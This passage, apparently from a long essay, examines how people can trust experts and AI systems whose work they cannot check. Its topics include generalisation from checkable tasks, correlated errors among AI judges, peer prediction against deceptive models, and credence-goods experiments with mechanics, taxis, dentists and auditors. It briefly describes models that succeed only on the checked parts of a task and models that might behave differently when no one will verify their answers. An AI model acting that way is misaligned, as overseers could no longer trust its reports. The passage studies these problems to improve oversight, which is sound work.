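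Much of this is due to luck. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and one scientist believes this while another believes the figure is 80%. If the first three tosses are all heads, which happens about 22% of the time, the scientist who is wrong will have the better record, and others will move their opinions towards hers.

More tosses would normally expose her, but by then most of the community agrees with her. When people believe nearly the same thing, they make nearly the same predictions, so their records no longer show who is closer to the truth.

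Huang tested this explanation by changing the rules. Accuracy improved a great deal when the scientists waited for 50 tosses before taking any advice, but only a little when half of them chose their advisers at random, because some then listened to people with poor records. Waiting is not always practical, however, because some fields produce few predictions and a scientist who ignores a famous early result may have trouble publishing.

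The simulation is a stronger argument against relying on scientists' reputations than against relying on their track records. When the scientists took no advice, their records eventually showed which of them were most accurate. A patient who reads a surgeon's long record of results is in a similar position, because reading it does not change how he operates. The result also depends on how the scientists choose their advisers. Huang discusses a similar model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman, in which scientists learned slowly from experience whom to consult and ended up relying on the right people.

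### The records of AI systems

Huang recommends waiting for a long record, which is easy to do with an AI system because a developer can test it on many cases with known answers before anyone relies on it.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports such a record for MAI-DxO, a system that works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests before it settles on a diagnosis. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time. General physicians were right 36% of the time with reference materials and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

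A system could not get such results by guessing, because there are far too many possible diagnoses. The forecasting theorems don't apply here, since they concern probabilities rather than definite answers. The results are therefore strong evidence that the system is better than a general physician at finding the diagnosis in cases like these, although hospitals normally pass their hardest cases to specialists.

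This result is weaker evidence about patients whose illness nobody ever identifies. The researchers could score only cases with a known diagnosis, so somebody had already solved every case in the study. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital that could begin to answer that question.

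Calibration can be misleading in AI systems too. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly could report 60% confidence in every answer. It would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence levels wouldn't help a user decide which answers to check.

A single score also may not show how consistent a model is. A model that gets 90% of the questions on a test right may always fail on the same tenth of them, or it may have a one-in-ten chance of failing on each. In the second case, it would get a question right five times in a row only 59% of the time. An overseer who gives the model a job with many steps needs to know which case applies, and she can find out only by asking the same questions repeatedly.

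Tests become less useful as models improve, because once every model gets nearly everything right, the scores no longer show which is better. Examiners can write harder questions, but they need more expertise to mark the answers, and on the hardest questions they may not agree on the right answer.

### Answers that come late or never

Some work is hard to check at first but easier to check later. A plan for entering a new market may be impossible to judge when an AI system writes it, but six months later an overseer can see whether its predictions came true. She can prepare for this by having the system write down what she should expect to see by then.

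Delayed answers have drawbacks, however. In six months the developer may have replaced the model. If the overseer followed the plan and sales rose, she won't know whether they would have risen without it, just as the patient with a cold doesn't know whether the pill worked. And she may need the answer before she acts, as a company does when it decides whether a powerful model is safe to release.

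Waiting does not help with other questions. After two years, researchers may still disagree about whether a programme of alignment research was a good idea, or whether a theory of how a model works internally was sound. Nguyen's cognitive islands, such as morality, are an extreme case. Machine-checked proof can settle some disputes that used to depend on trust, but only when somebody can state the question formally.

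When a question can't be checked, an expert's record has to come from other questions. Analysts who combine experts' estimates of risk sometimes ask each expert some questions with known answers. They then give the experts who did well on those questions more weight in estimating the quantities that nobody knows. To check the method, they can set aside some of the questions with known answers and see whether experts' scores on the rest predict their scores on the ones set aside. This is a reasonable check, but it can only show that success carries over from some checkable questions to others.

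There are two reasons to expect success on checkable questions to carry over less well to uncheckable ones. First, people learn from finding out that they were wrong. A weather forecaster learns every day whether the last forecast was right, while someone who predicts the distant future may repeat the same mistake throughout a career. Second, an expert who can tell which of his answers people will check may be careful only with those. A financial adviser could give excellent tips about next month's share prices while selling pensions that will disappoint his clients in 30 years.

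### Training on tasks that people can check

AI developers face the same question when they train a model. They can reliably reward it only on tasks that someone can score, but they want it to do well on the others too. Bowkis and colleagues examine the hope that skill will *generalise*, meaning that a model trained on checkable tasks will also do well on related uncheckable ones.

They give the example of a model that has to design an experiment to reveal whether another model is honest. Overseers would struggle to judge such a design. They could instead train the model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because predictions are easy to score. This might work, since a model that predicts the results well may have learned a lot about what makes models honest or dishonest. But if the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the model will have learned to predict something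 else. The overseers could not find this out from its experimental designs, because judging those was the original problem.

Models already do well at tasks with no clear right answer, such as writing, but this is not much evidence that skill carries over to tasks on which human judgement is poor. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people are fairly good judges of writing, so developers could train models on it directly.

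Wen and colleagues trained a small programming model on two simple tests. Their result gives some reason for caution, because it shows that a model can succeed on the part of a task that people check without getting better at the rest.

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to find out whether training has carried over to hard tasks. Researchers could develop a theory of generalisation good enough to predict it, or get better at evaluating those tasks directly. Neither is available yet for the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues most.

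In the meantime, they suggest experiments on tasks that are hard for some people to check but not for others. For instance, laypeople could supervise a model on medical questions, and doctors could then mark the results. Researchers could also give a model a research problem that people solved only after its training data ended, then check its answer against the known solution.

Such experiments would be more informative if they varied the gap between training and testing. Researchers might train a model only on physics problems that a school pupil can check, then test it on problems that need a graduate, a professor or several more years of research to check. If the model did almost as well at each level, they would have some reason to expect it to do well slightly beyond the last one, but if its results got steadily worse, they would know not to trust it there. The experiment could still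 miss a model that behaves differently when it detects that nobody will ever be able to check its answer.

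## When do several opinions count as more than one?

An overseer who cannot check an answer herself can ask a second expert. If a second doctor or AI model gives the same answer, she will probably feel surer of it. Whether she should be surer depends on how the second expert came to agree.

### What a second endorsement is worth

Goldman answers this with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose an expert hears 200 claims, 100 true and 100 false, and endorses 80 of the true ones and 30 of the false ones. Of the 110 claims he endorses, 80 are true, so his endorsement raises a claim's chance of being true from 50% to about 73%.

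Now suppose a second expert endorses the same claim. The layperson needs to know how many of his 80 true claims this expert would endorse, and how many of his 30 false ones:

| Second expert | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the first | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Follows the first at random | 40% | 40% | 73% |
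| Checks the first's reasons | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| Works independently | 80% | 30% | 88% |

In general, if H is the claim and X and Y are the two endorsements:

P(H | X, Y) / P(not H | X, Y) = P(H) / P(not H) × P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)

The last fraction is the second expert's contribution. It equals 1 if she is just as likely to agree when the first expert is wrong as when he is right, in which case her agreement adds nothing. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*. She doesn't have to copy everything, as the second row shows.

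Goldman describes two ways a second expert can do better than this. She can bypass the first expert, for example by running her own experiment. Or she can listen to his reasons, look for objections he missed, and agree only if his reasons withstand them.

Counting opinions can therefore mislead. Suppose a guru and ten followers who copy him endorse a claim, while two experts who work independently reject it. If the guru and the two dissenters are each as reliable as the expert in the example, the claim has only an 18% chance of being true, even though eleven of the thirteen people endorse it.

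The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that laypeople could assume experts are independent unless they have evidence to the contrary. Goldman replied that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third parties, and that laypeople can know this. He still thinks a layperson may presume some independence among scientists who criticise one another, and may side with them when nearly all agree. He is much more doubtful about relying on a modest majority.

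### Followers who choose well

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) rejects the principle that an opinion wholly dependent on another adds nothing to it. In *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt explain his objection with the example of a weather forecaster whose prediction several sensible people repeat. These people may be bad at forecasting the weather but good at judging forecasters. If they follow this one because they know his record, their agreement is evidence that he is reliable.

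Suppose a listener thinks the forecaster is equally likely to be good or useless. A good forecaster endorses 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones, while a useless one endorses half of both kinds. If the listener thought a claim was 50% likely to be true, the forecaster's endorsement raises that only to 62%. Now suppose the listener has a friend who knows forecasters' records and follows 90% of the good ones and 20% of the useless ones. If the friend repeats the forecast, the probability rises to 69%.

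Coady is right that a follower's agreement can add evidence, but this case does not refute Goldman's formula. As far as the listener can tell, her friend has a 63% chance of agreeing with the forecaster when the forecaster is right and a 46% chance when he is wrong, because good forecasters are right more often. The friend is therefore not a non-discriminating reflector, someone who is equally likely to agree in either case. The guru's followers are non-discriminating reflectors, because they would follow the guru whatever his record.

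No number of such well-informed followers can raise the listener's confidence above 73%, because that is how confident the forecaster's word would make her if she were certain that he was good. A second good forecaster who worked independently could raise it further.

In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett separates a follower's judgement of an expert from the follower's agreement with what the expert says. He imagines a student, Chad, who decides that his classmate Beth is reliable and copies her exam answer. An observer who already knows what Chad thinks of Beth gains no further reason to trust her from seeing the copied answer, and would have just as much reason if Chad had missed the exam. Coady's objection is therefore a good reason to ask who trusts an expert and why, but not to count those people again each time they repeat something the expert says.

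### Agreement without contact

Experts can lack independence even if they have never heard of one another. In another of Barnett's examples, one person tells the sex of chickens by how they move their heads, while millions of others go by how they strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and everyone applies their method correctly. The one person says a certain chicken is female, and the millions say it is male.

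A bystander should give each answer a 50% chance. The millions may all have discovered their method separately, but anyone who knew they shared it could have predicted that they would agree. Barnett's general test is that an opinion adds nothing if an observer who knew the others could have predicted it with certainty.

Contact between experts can also make their agreement more reliable. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, points out that two experts with different knowledge may together be able to rule out alternatives that neither could rule out alone. Their opinions are then more closely linked, but the value of the added agreement depends on whether they agree on true claims or false ones.

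Two independent experts like the one in the first example would both endorse 64 of 100 true claims and 9 of 100 false ones. Suppose they begin discussing their work and jointly endorse 11 more claims. If all 11 are true, a claim they both endorse has an 89% chance of being true, up from 88%. If all 11 are false, the chance drops to 76%. The second result is more likely on a committee whose members feel pressure to present a united front. Wright mentions this pressure as a risk for expert commissions in Norway and Sweden.

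### Second opinions in markets

In a market, the possibility of a second opinion may also change what the first expert does. A mechanic who invents a fault may lose the customer if another mechanic contradicts him. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer note that this threat alone might reduce fraud if a second opinion is cheap enough. Since 2016, German patients have been entitled to a free second opinion before certain operations that doctors tend to recommend unnecessarily.

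Second opinions might also make experts work harder. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a model by Pesendorfer and Wolinsky (2003) in which an expert must make an effort to find out what a customer needs, and the customer cannot see whether he did. All treatments have the same cost and the same price, so the expert has no reason to lie, as with equal markups, but he may guess to save himself the effort.

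The model has infinitely many possible treatments, so an expert who guesses has no chance of matching anyone else's recommendation. A match therefore shows that both experts did the work, so customers look for two recommendations that match.

Even so, customers cannot make every expert careful, because then nobody would pay for a second opinion. Some experts still guess when this market works. It can also fail completely, with every expert guessing and every customer leaving.

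The assumed number of treatments matters a great deal. With only two treatments, two experts who guessed would agree half the time. Two mechanics who had learned the same mistaken rule of thumb would agree even more often.

Laboratory experiments provide some evidence that second opinions help. Agarwal and colleagues (2019) found that second opinions led to more trade and more correct treatment. Mimra and colleagues (2016) found that they reduced overtreatment, but made the market significantly more efficient only when they were cheap.

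A field experiment with Swiss dentists was less encouraging. Gottschalk and colleagues (2020) sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. The patient told some of the dentists that he had put his X-ray on a website where other dentists give free advice and was waiting for a reply. Of the dentists he told, 27% recommended unnecessary treatment, compared with 29% of the rest, and the difference was not significant.

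The dentists may not have taken the website seriously, or they may have sincerely believed that the patient needed treatment. Either way, a real second opinion could have helped him much more than the threat of one. If dentists made such recommendations independently, two in a row would make them only about 8% of the time. The figure would be higher if they had learned the same bad habits.

Second opinions can even encourage fraud. In a model by Alger and Salanié (2006), sellers recommend the expensive treatment to everyone, because a customer who learned that his problem was minor could take the diagnosis to a cheaper seller.

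### When AI models make the same mistake

An overseer can get a second opinion from another company's AI model in seconds. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied how independent such opinions are, using hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because good models will agree on many right answers anyway.

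On one set of questions, each with three wrong options, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected by chance. On another set, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

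Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have got no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so shared errors do not explain the whole gap. But applying to more employers helped the rejected applicants much less than it would have if the models had judged independently.

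To see what shared errors cost an overseer, suppose that two models each get 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 81 questions and both wrong on 1, so they would agree on 82. Suppose they actually agree on 91. A standard measure of similarity divides the extra agreement by the most there could have been:

(91 − 82) / (100 − 82) = 0.5

The models must then both be right on 85.5 questions on average and both wrong on 5.5. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time, compared with 99% if their errors were independent. An overseer who investigated only the questions on which they disagreed would find 4.5 of the first model's 10 errors, compared with 9 if the errors were independent.

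Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to take each model's confidence into account. They used it to study AI judges, which are models that mark other models' work. All nine judges they tested gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for each model's accuracy.

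A large version of Alibaba's Qwen marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama, even though Llama had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller Qwen 41%. A judge that shares a model's false belief will mark the resulting answer as correct, so choosing a judge from another company helps only if it makes different mistakes.

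### Panels of AI judges

Many developers use several AI judges and trust the majority. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how many independent judges such a panel is worth. If it has n judges and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the effective number is:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Their main panel had ten judges with an average correlation of about 0.21, so it removes about as much random error as 3.5 independent judges would. This does not mean that any three or four of the panel's judges would do as well as all ten.

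More accurate AI judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time on a standard test. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

An overseer could add weaker models that make different mistakes, but the added independence may not make up for their lower accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five much less accurate judges to a panel of six strong ones, the panel's effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for just the three strong judges from different companies.

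Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine somewhat older models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the panel was worth 2.2 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the models all agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with the 99.99% Kohli calculated for independent judges.

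This test counted the answer most of 100 people gave as correct, and Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But a legal test with an answer key gave a similar result. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but the vote could not show which one.

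Cleverer ways of counting votes help only a little. Kohli tried methods such as giving more weight to accurate judges, but these recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even when they could use the right answers.

Asking the same model again is usually worse than asking a different one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. In one comparison, the correlation between errors was 0.91 for two answers from the same model and 0.59 for answers from different models.

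Hossain and colleagues recommend testing the judges on a small set of questions with trusted answers to find out which mistakes the judges share. This is good advice where such answers exist, but the judges may share other mistakes on questions that nobody can check.

### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

*Peer prediction* is a way to reward honest answers without knowing which answers are right. It scores each answer by how much that answer helps predict other people's answers.

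Take two independent experts who each endorse 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones, and suppose that half of all claims are true. Before hearing from either, a predictor gives the second expert a 55% chance of endorsing a claim. If the first expert endorses it, the predictor raises this to 66%, and if he rejects it, she lowers it to 41%. His score compares the probabilities she gave to the second expert's actual answer, A₂, before and after hearing his own, A₁:

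score = log P(A₂ | A₁) − log P(A₂)

If the first expert privately believes the claim, the second has a 66% chance of endorsing it. If the first expert says what he believes, he moves the predictor's forecast to 66% and earns about 0.03 on average. If he lies, he moves it to 41%, which is further from 66% than where it started, and loses about 0.10. An expert who endorsed every claim would earn nothing once the predictor knew his habit, because his answers would not change her forecast.

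*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies this to language models, with a possibly much weaker model as the predictor. It relies on a theorem that no participant can expect to gain by lying if the others are honest, and that no other stable pattern of behaviour gives any of them a higher reward. The theorem assumes that everyone has the same view of how the answers tend to go together. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is still approximately the best policy without this assumption, given enough participants and predictors from a sufficiently varied population.

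The researchers then tested the method on models that gave deceptive answers. Ordinary AI judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked even when the size gap was more than 100 times, and it resisted deception better as the gap grew. The researchers also retrained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that malicious training had made less truthful. Rewards based on the predictions of a model about a sixtieth of its size restored most of the lost truthfulness.

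These results are promising against deception, but an honest answer can still be false. Barnett's millions of chicken-sexers would predict one another's answers perfectly even on the chickens their method gets wrong. If most of the models in a group have learned the same myth, each can earn a good score by repeating it.

Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed model has an advantage, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. A model that knew the myth was false could in principle help the predictor foresee that the others would repeat it. But the predictor would have to recognise that the question commonly misleads models. Otherwise, the correct answer would lead her to expect the others to answer correctly too, and the model that gave it would lose points.

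## Do liability, reputation and inspection keep human experts honest?

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, a seller is honest if she has to solve the customer's problem (liability) or if the customer can see which treatment she provided (verifiability). Reputation adds nothing in the simplest version of the model. Economists have since tested these predictions on students in laboratories and on working experts who did not know anyone was studying them.

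### A market in the laboratory

Dulleck and colleagues recruited 936 students to trade using the costs and values from the earlier worked example. Each group of eight had four sellers and four customers, who traded for 16 rounds. The students earned about €14 on average.

The researchers switched four features of the market on or off: liability, verifiability, customers' ability to recognise a seller they had met before, and competition, which let customers choose among four sellers. This made 16 conditions, and each student took part in only one. The table shows what share of the possible gains from trade the students achieved in each:

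| Market | Neither rule | Verifiability only | Liability only | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Recognisable sellers | 27% | 30% | 72% | 71% |
| Competition | 13% | 34% | 92% | 88% |
| Recognisable sellers and competition | 14% | 46% | 96% | 93% |

Every condition with liability did better than every condition without it, partly because liability was perfectly enforced in this experiment. A seller could not give the cheap treatment to a customer with a major problem, so no customer had to complain, find proof or go to court.

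In the baseline market, customers met a random, anonymous seller in each round. Theory predicts no trade without liability or verifiability, but customers accepted 45% of the time. Sellers then undertreated 53% of those with a major problem. Verifiability alone hardly helped. Customers accepted 50% of the time, and sellers undertreated 60% of those with a major problem. Liability raised trade to 82%, with or without verifiability.

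Customers in the two baseline conditions without liability earned about 1 per round on average, less than the 1.6 they would have earned by refusing every offer. They learned this slowly, partly because the cheap treatment always works on a minor problem, so even a seller who cheated at every opportunity would satisfy half of her customers. Customers traded 57% of the time in the round after a successful treatment, but only 32% after an undertreatment.

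### Why verifiability failed

In theory, verifiability works because sellers choose equal markups, such as prices of 6 and 10 for treatments that cost 2 and 6. In the experiment, only about 4% of price lists had equal markups. About 95% had a larger markup on the cheap treatment, which rewards undertreatment. The most common prices under verifiability were 6 and 8, a markup of 4 on the cheap treatment and 2 on the expensive one.

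At those prices, the seller and the customer would each earn 3 on average if she always provided and charged for the right treatment. But she earns 4 from the cheap treatment and 2 from the expensive one. A customer who expected her to always choose the cheap one would refuse to buy, because he would be paying 6 for an even chance of a solution worth 10.

Even when sellers chose equal markups, they gave the expensive treatment to 40% of the customers who needed only the cheap one. This figure comes from few cases, but Dulleck and colleagues have a plausible explanation. The most common equal-markup prices were 4 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, which earned the seller 2 either way. A customer with a minor problem gained 6 from the cheap treatment but only 2 from the expensive one. A seller who disliked earning less than her customer could therefore choose the expensive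 treatment and make their gains equal without losing any money.

Other sellers were honest even though no rule forced them to be. With neither liability nor verifiability, 27% of sellers provided the right treatment in all 16 rounds, and 16% did so with verifiability alone. However, their honesty was rarely tested, because at those levels of trade an average seller met only about four customers with a major problem in the whole experiment.

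Such sellers help explain why the market with neither rule did better than predicted. In theory, every seller in that market cheats, so honest sellers can only improve the result.

Even when they were liable, sellers who could hide which treatment they had provided still billed for the expensive one in 75% of the cases where they could overcharge. This did customers little harm because the prices of the two treatments were usually close. But customers paid somewhat more for the protection, an average of 7.8 per treatment compared with 7.1 when neither rule applied.

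### Reputation and competition

Reputation was weak in this experiment. Customers who could recognise sellers remembered how each one had treated them, but did not know how those sellers had treated anyone else. When neither rule applied, being able to recognise sellers made customers more willing to trust them. Trade rose from 45% to 63%, and overcharging fell from 88% to 62%. But sellers were no more likely to help customers with a major problem, and still undertreated 56% of them.

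Earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran found much larger benefits from reputation. In their markets, every buyer needed high quality, so buyers always noticed when they received low quality. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that reputation matters less when some cheating goes unnoticed, which is the difficulty with credence goods.

Competition cut prices by about 2 and, with neither rule in place, raised trade from 45% to 73%, but sellers went on undertreating. With liability alone, customers' average earnings rose from 2.1 to 4.6, while sellers' earnings fell to 1.2. That is less than sellers would have made by serving nobody, so in a real market some of them would probably have closed.

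*What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?*, a study of German garages, is more favourable to competition. It uses results from a motoring association's regular checks and finds that stronger competition reduces a garage's incentive to cheat. It accounts for the garages' competence, finances and concern for their reputation. But garages were not randomly assigned to more or less competitive areas, so those areas may have differed in other ways too.

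### Experts at work

Students playing for a few euros may not behave like people who repair cars for a living. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that more than half of the repairs mechanics made during undercover visits in Henry Schneider's field experiment were unnecessary. Schneider found no sign that concern for reputation improved the service, but he could not rule out that some of the mechanics were incompetent rather than dishonest.

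*What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2011) studies taxis to avoid this difficulty. Drivers rarely misunderstand where a passenger needs to go, and in Athens they keep all the extra money from a detour or an inflated fare.

Three undercover passengers made the same taxi trip a minute or two apart. The first gave the destination in Greek. The second also spoke Greek, but asked whether the driver knew the address and said he did not know the city well. The third said the same in English. Because fares follow national rules, a driver would expect the second passenger to know the tariff but not the route, and the third to know neither. Each passenger carried a hidden GPS recorder, which let the researchers compare the routes and calculate the correct fares.

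*Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) reports that, across 348 taxi rides on 16 routes, drivers took the two passengers who said they did not know the city on detours about twice as long as the local passenger's. The detours were still fairly short. They made up about 5% of an average 13-kilometre trip and added less than €1 to the fare, according to Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), who worked on the study.

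Drivers overcharged 23% of the English speakers and 6% of the Greek speakers, adding about €3, a quarter of the fare. So drivers took detours with passengers who could not judge the route and inflated the bills of passengers who could not judge the tariff.

The study also gives some reason to trust experts. Drivers charged 77% of the apparent foreigners correctly, even though they would probably never see them again and could have kept any overcharge. Neither reputation nor the passenger's knowledge explains this well.

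Balafoutas advises customers not to look clueless. A passenger can follow the route on a phone, and a patient might mention an imaginary doctor in the family. The phone is the better protection because it lets the passenger check the route. Inventing a relative is easy, so if many patients did it, doctors would have little reason to believe any of them.

Customers may also check less when somebody else pays. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) took computers to randomly selected repair shops in Austria to see whether the shops would exploit this. According to TechSpot, they bought identical refurbished computers and disabled one of the two memory chips in each. When the computer started, a message correctly identified the memory as the problem, so finding the fault took little skill. Every customer asked for an itemised bill, and half added that they needed it because their insurance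 would cover the repair.

When customers did not mention insurance, the average repair cost about €70. When they did, the bill was more than 80% higher, mainly because shops charged for more working time and replaced parts that did not need replacing. In a survey, repair shops explained that insured customers were less likely to worry about the cost. Itemising the bill did not prevent the overcharging, because a customer usually cannot tell whether a repair really took the three hours listed.

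In the experiment with Swiss dentists, more than a quarter recommended unnecessary treatment, but this result is harder to interpret. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that dentists recommended unnecessary treatment significantly more often when the patient appeared to have a low social and economic status. Honest mistakes in reading an X-ray should not depend on the patient's status. But a dentist might sincerely expect a poorer patient to put off the next check-up, and so recommend early treatment as a precaution.

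Overtreatment was rare in the baseline laboratory market, at 2% to 6%, but it seems to be a major problem in medicine. Dulleck and colleagues point out that doctors often cannot set their own fees, that those fees may reward expensive treatment, and that insurers rather than patients usually pay. Doctors may also be unsure what a patient needs, and fear a lawsuit if they do too little.

### When reputation discourages the right repair

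Reputation did little good in the laboratory, and it can also do harm. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) shows this with the example of a mechanic who either is honest or replaces every engine. Half of all cars need a new engine, and the other half need only a tune-up. Each driver visits once and can see the mechanic's past repairs, but not whether they were the right ones.

Suppose an honest mechanic always makes the right repair, a dishonest one makes it half the time by accident, and drivers want at least a 75% chance of getting it. Drivers will then hire any mechanic they think is at least 50% likely to be honest.

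Now suppose drivers put the chance that a mechanic is honest at 60%, and an honest mechanic gets a car that needs a new engine. If he replaces the engine, drivers will lower their estimate to 43% at best, and nobody will hire him again. If he does a tune-up, they will be certain he is honest, because a dishonest mechanic never does one. An honest mechanic who cares enough about future business will therefore do the tune-up, even though it is the wrong repair.

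Drivers can foresee this, so they will not hire him at 60% either, or at any estimate under 67%, because one engine replacement would then take him below 50%. But if nobody hires him below 67%, he has the same reason to avoid replacing an engine at slightly higher estimates. The cut-off rises to 80%, then to 89%, and on towards 100%, so eventually even a small doubt puts an honest mechanic out of work.

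The mechanic would be better off if drivers could not see his past repairs. He would then have nothing to gain from an unsuitable tune-up, and drivers who thought him 60% likely to be honest would hire him.

The problem arises because each driver cares only about his one visit. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses are avoidable if customers also have long-term interests. A taxi company with 50 cars, for instance, could accept one engine replacement to see what the mechanic recommends for the next few cars. It would also help if someone examined the old engines, because an honest mechanic could then replace a worn-out one without looking like a fraud.

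### Who checks the inspectors?

An inspection is useful only if it examines the right thing. Kerschbamer and Sutter note that a mechanic can show a customer worn parts from someone else's car, and that a patient would find it extremely hard to check what an infusion contains. An inspector with the right equipment could do better, but customers would then have to trust the inspector.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution for the regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors, so an auditor who reported high readings risked losing a client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised trial of a different system. Under the usual arrangement, auditors often reported that plants were just within the legal limit when they were above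 it.

For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers made several changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They had other technicians repeat some of the measurements, without telling the auditors in advance which ones.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Auditors under the new system reported higher, more accurate readings and were much less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. The plants also cut their emissions, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most. Auditors had evidently been able to measure pollution all along, which suggests that many of the earlier false reports came from dishonesty rather than incompetence.

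The trial cannot show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. A second team could repeat the auditors' measurements at the same chimney because a plant keeps polluting after the auditor leaves. Checking an expert's work is harder when the evidence is gone, as when a mechanic has thrown away the old brakes.

### Liability when the diagnosis is uncertain

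Experts in the 2011 experiment always knew what their customers needed. *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets. An experiment* (Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues, 2023) dropped this assumption in a laboratory market with 576 students. Each customer had a 40% chance of having a major problem, and solving their problem was worth 150 to them. The cheap service cost the expert 20 and the expensive one 60. Customers could see which service they got, and an expert who gave the cheap service to a customer with a major problem owed that customer 50 in compensation.

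Some experts received an exact diagnosis, and others one that was right 70% of the time. When an expert in the second group received a diagnosis of a minor problem, there was still a 22% chance that the problem was major. The cheap service was still slightly better overall, because it saved 40 in costs while the risk of failure cost the customer 33 on average.

But the expert may have a different incentive. At prices of 60 and 100, she earns 40 from either service before paying any compensation. The cheap one exposes her to an expected payment of 11, so she earns more by selling everyone the expensive service. Equal markups, which should keep her honest when she is certain, now give her a reason to overtreat.

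The differences were in the predicted direction but small. Experts followed an exact diagnosis 76.8% of the time and an uncertain one 70.4% of the time. They were about 12 percentage points more likely to follow the diagnosis when the price of the expensive service was 80 instead of 100, because they then earned less from it.

Experts who ignored a diagnosis that was right 70% of the time and gave everyone the expensive service may have been cautious rather than greedy. Balafoutas and colleagues point out that giving everyone the expensive service would have been best overall if the diagnosis had been right less than 65% of the time.

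In another version, experts could pay for a more accurate diagnosis. An exact one cost 10, less than it was worth to the expert and customer combined, but experts bought it only 14% of the time. In 18% of cases they spent nothing and got no diagnostic information. They spent less on diagnosis when insurance covered the customer's bill.

Higher compensation might not help. If the expert had to pay for the customer's whole loss of 150, providing the cheap service after diagnosing a minor problem would cost her 33 in expected compensation. At prices of 60 and 80, she would earn 7 from the cheap service and 20 from the expensive one, so the price list that worked best in the experiment would encourage overtreatment.

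With a flat fee, full compensation would lead the expert to choose the service that fits her diagnosis. If she diagnosed a minor problem, the cheap service would save her 40 and cost her 33 in expected compensation, so she would choose it. If she diagnosed a major problem, the cheap service would fail 61% of the time and cost her 91 in expected compensation, so she would choose the expensive one.

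But this assumes that every customer can prove the service failed. If only a third could, the expected compensation after a diagnosis of a major problem would fall from 91 to 30. That is less than the 40 she would save, so she would give everyone the cheap service, including people she believed needed the expensive one.

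## Do the same rules keep AI systems honest?

In Dulleck and colleagues' laboratory market, liability kept the students fairly honest, and some were honest even when no rule required it. An AI system that sells advice may be better than a student at working out which treatment pays more, and it may lack the student's reluctance to cheat.

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, put a language model into the same market. Four sellers competed for four customers in a single round, with the same treatment costs and the same value for a solution. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now old. In some markets it played everyone, and in others it sold to people. In a third kind, human sellers could let it set their prices and choose their treatments. The table shows how many customers bought:

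| Market | Neither rule | Liability |
|---|---|---|
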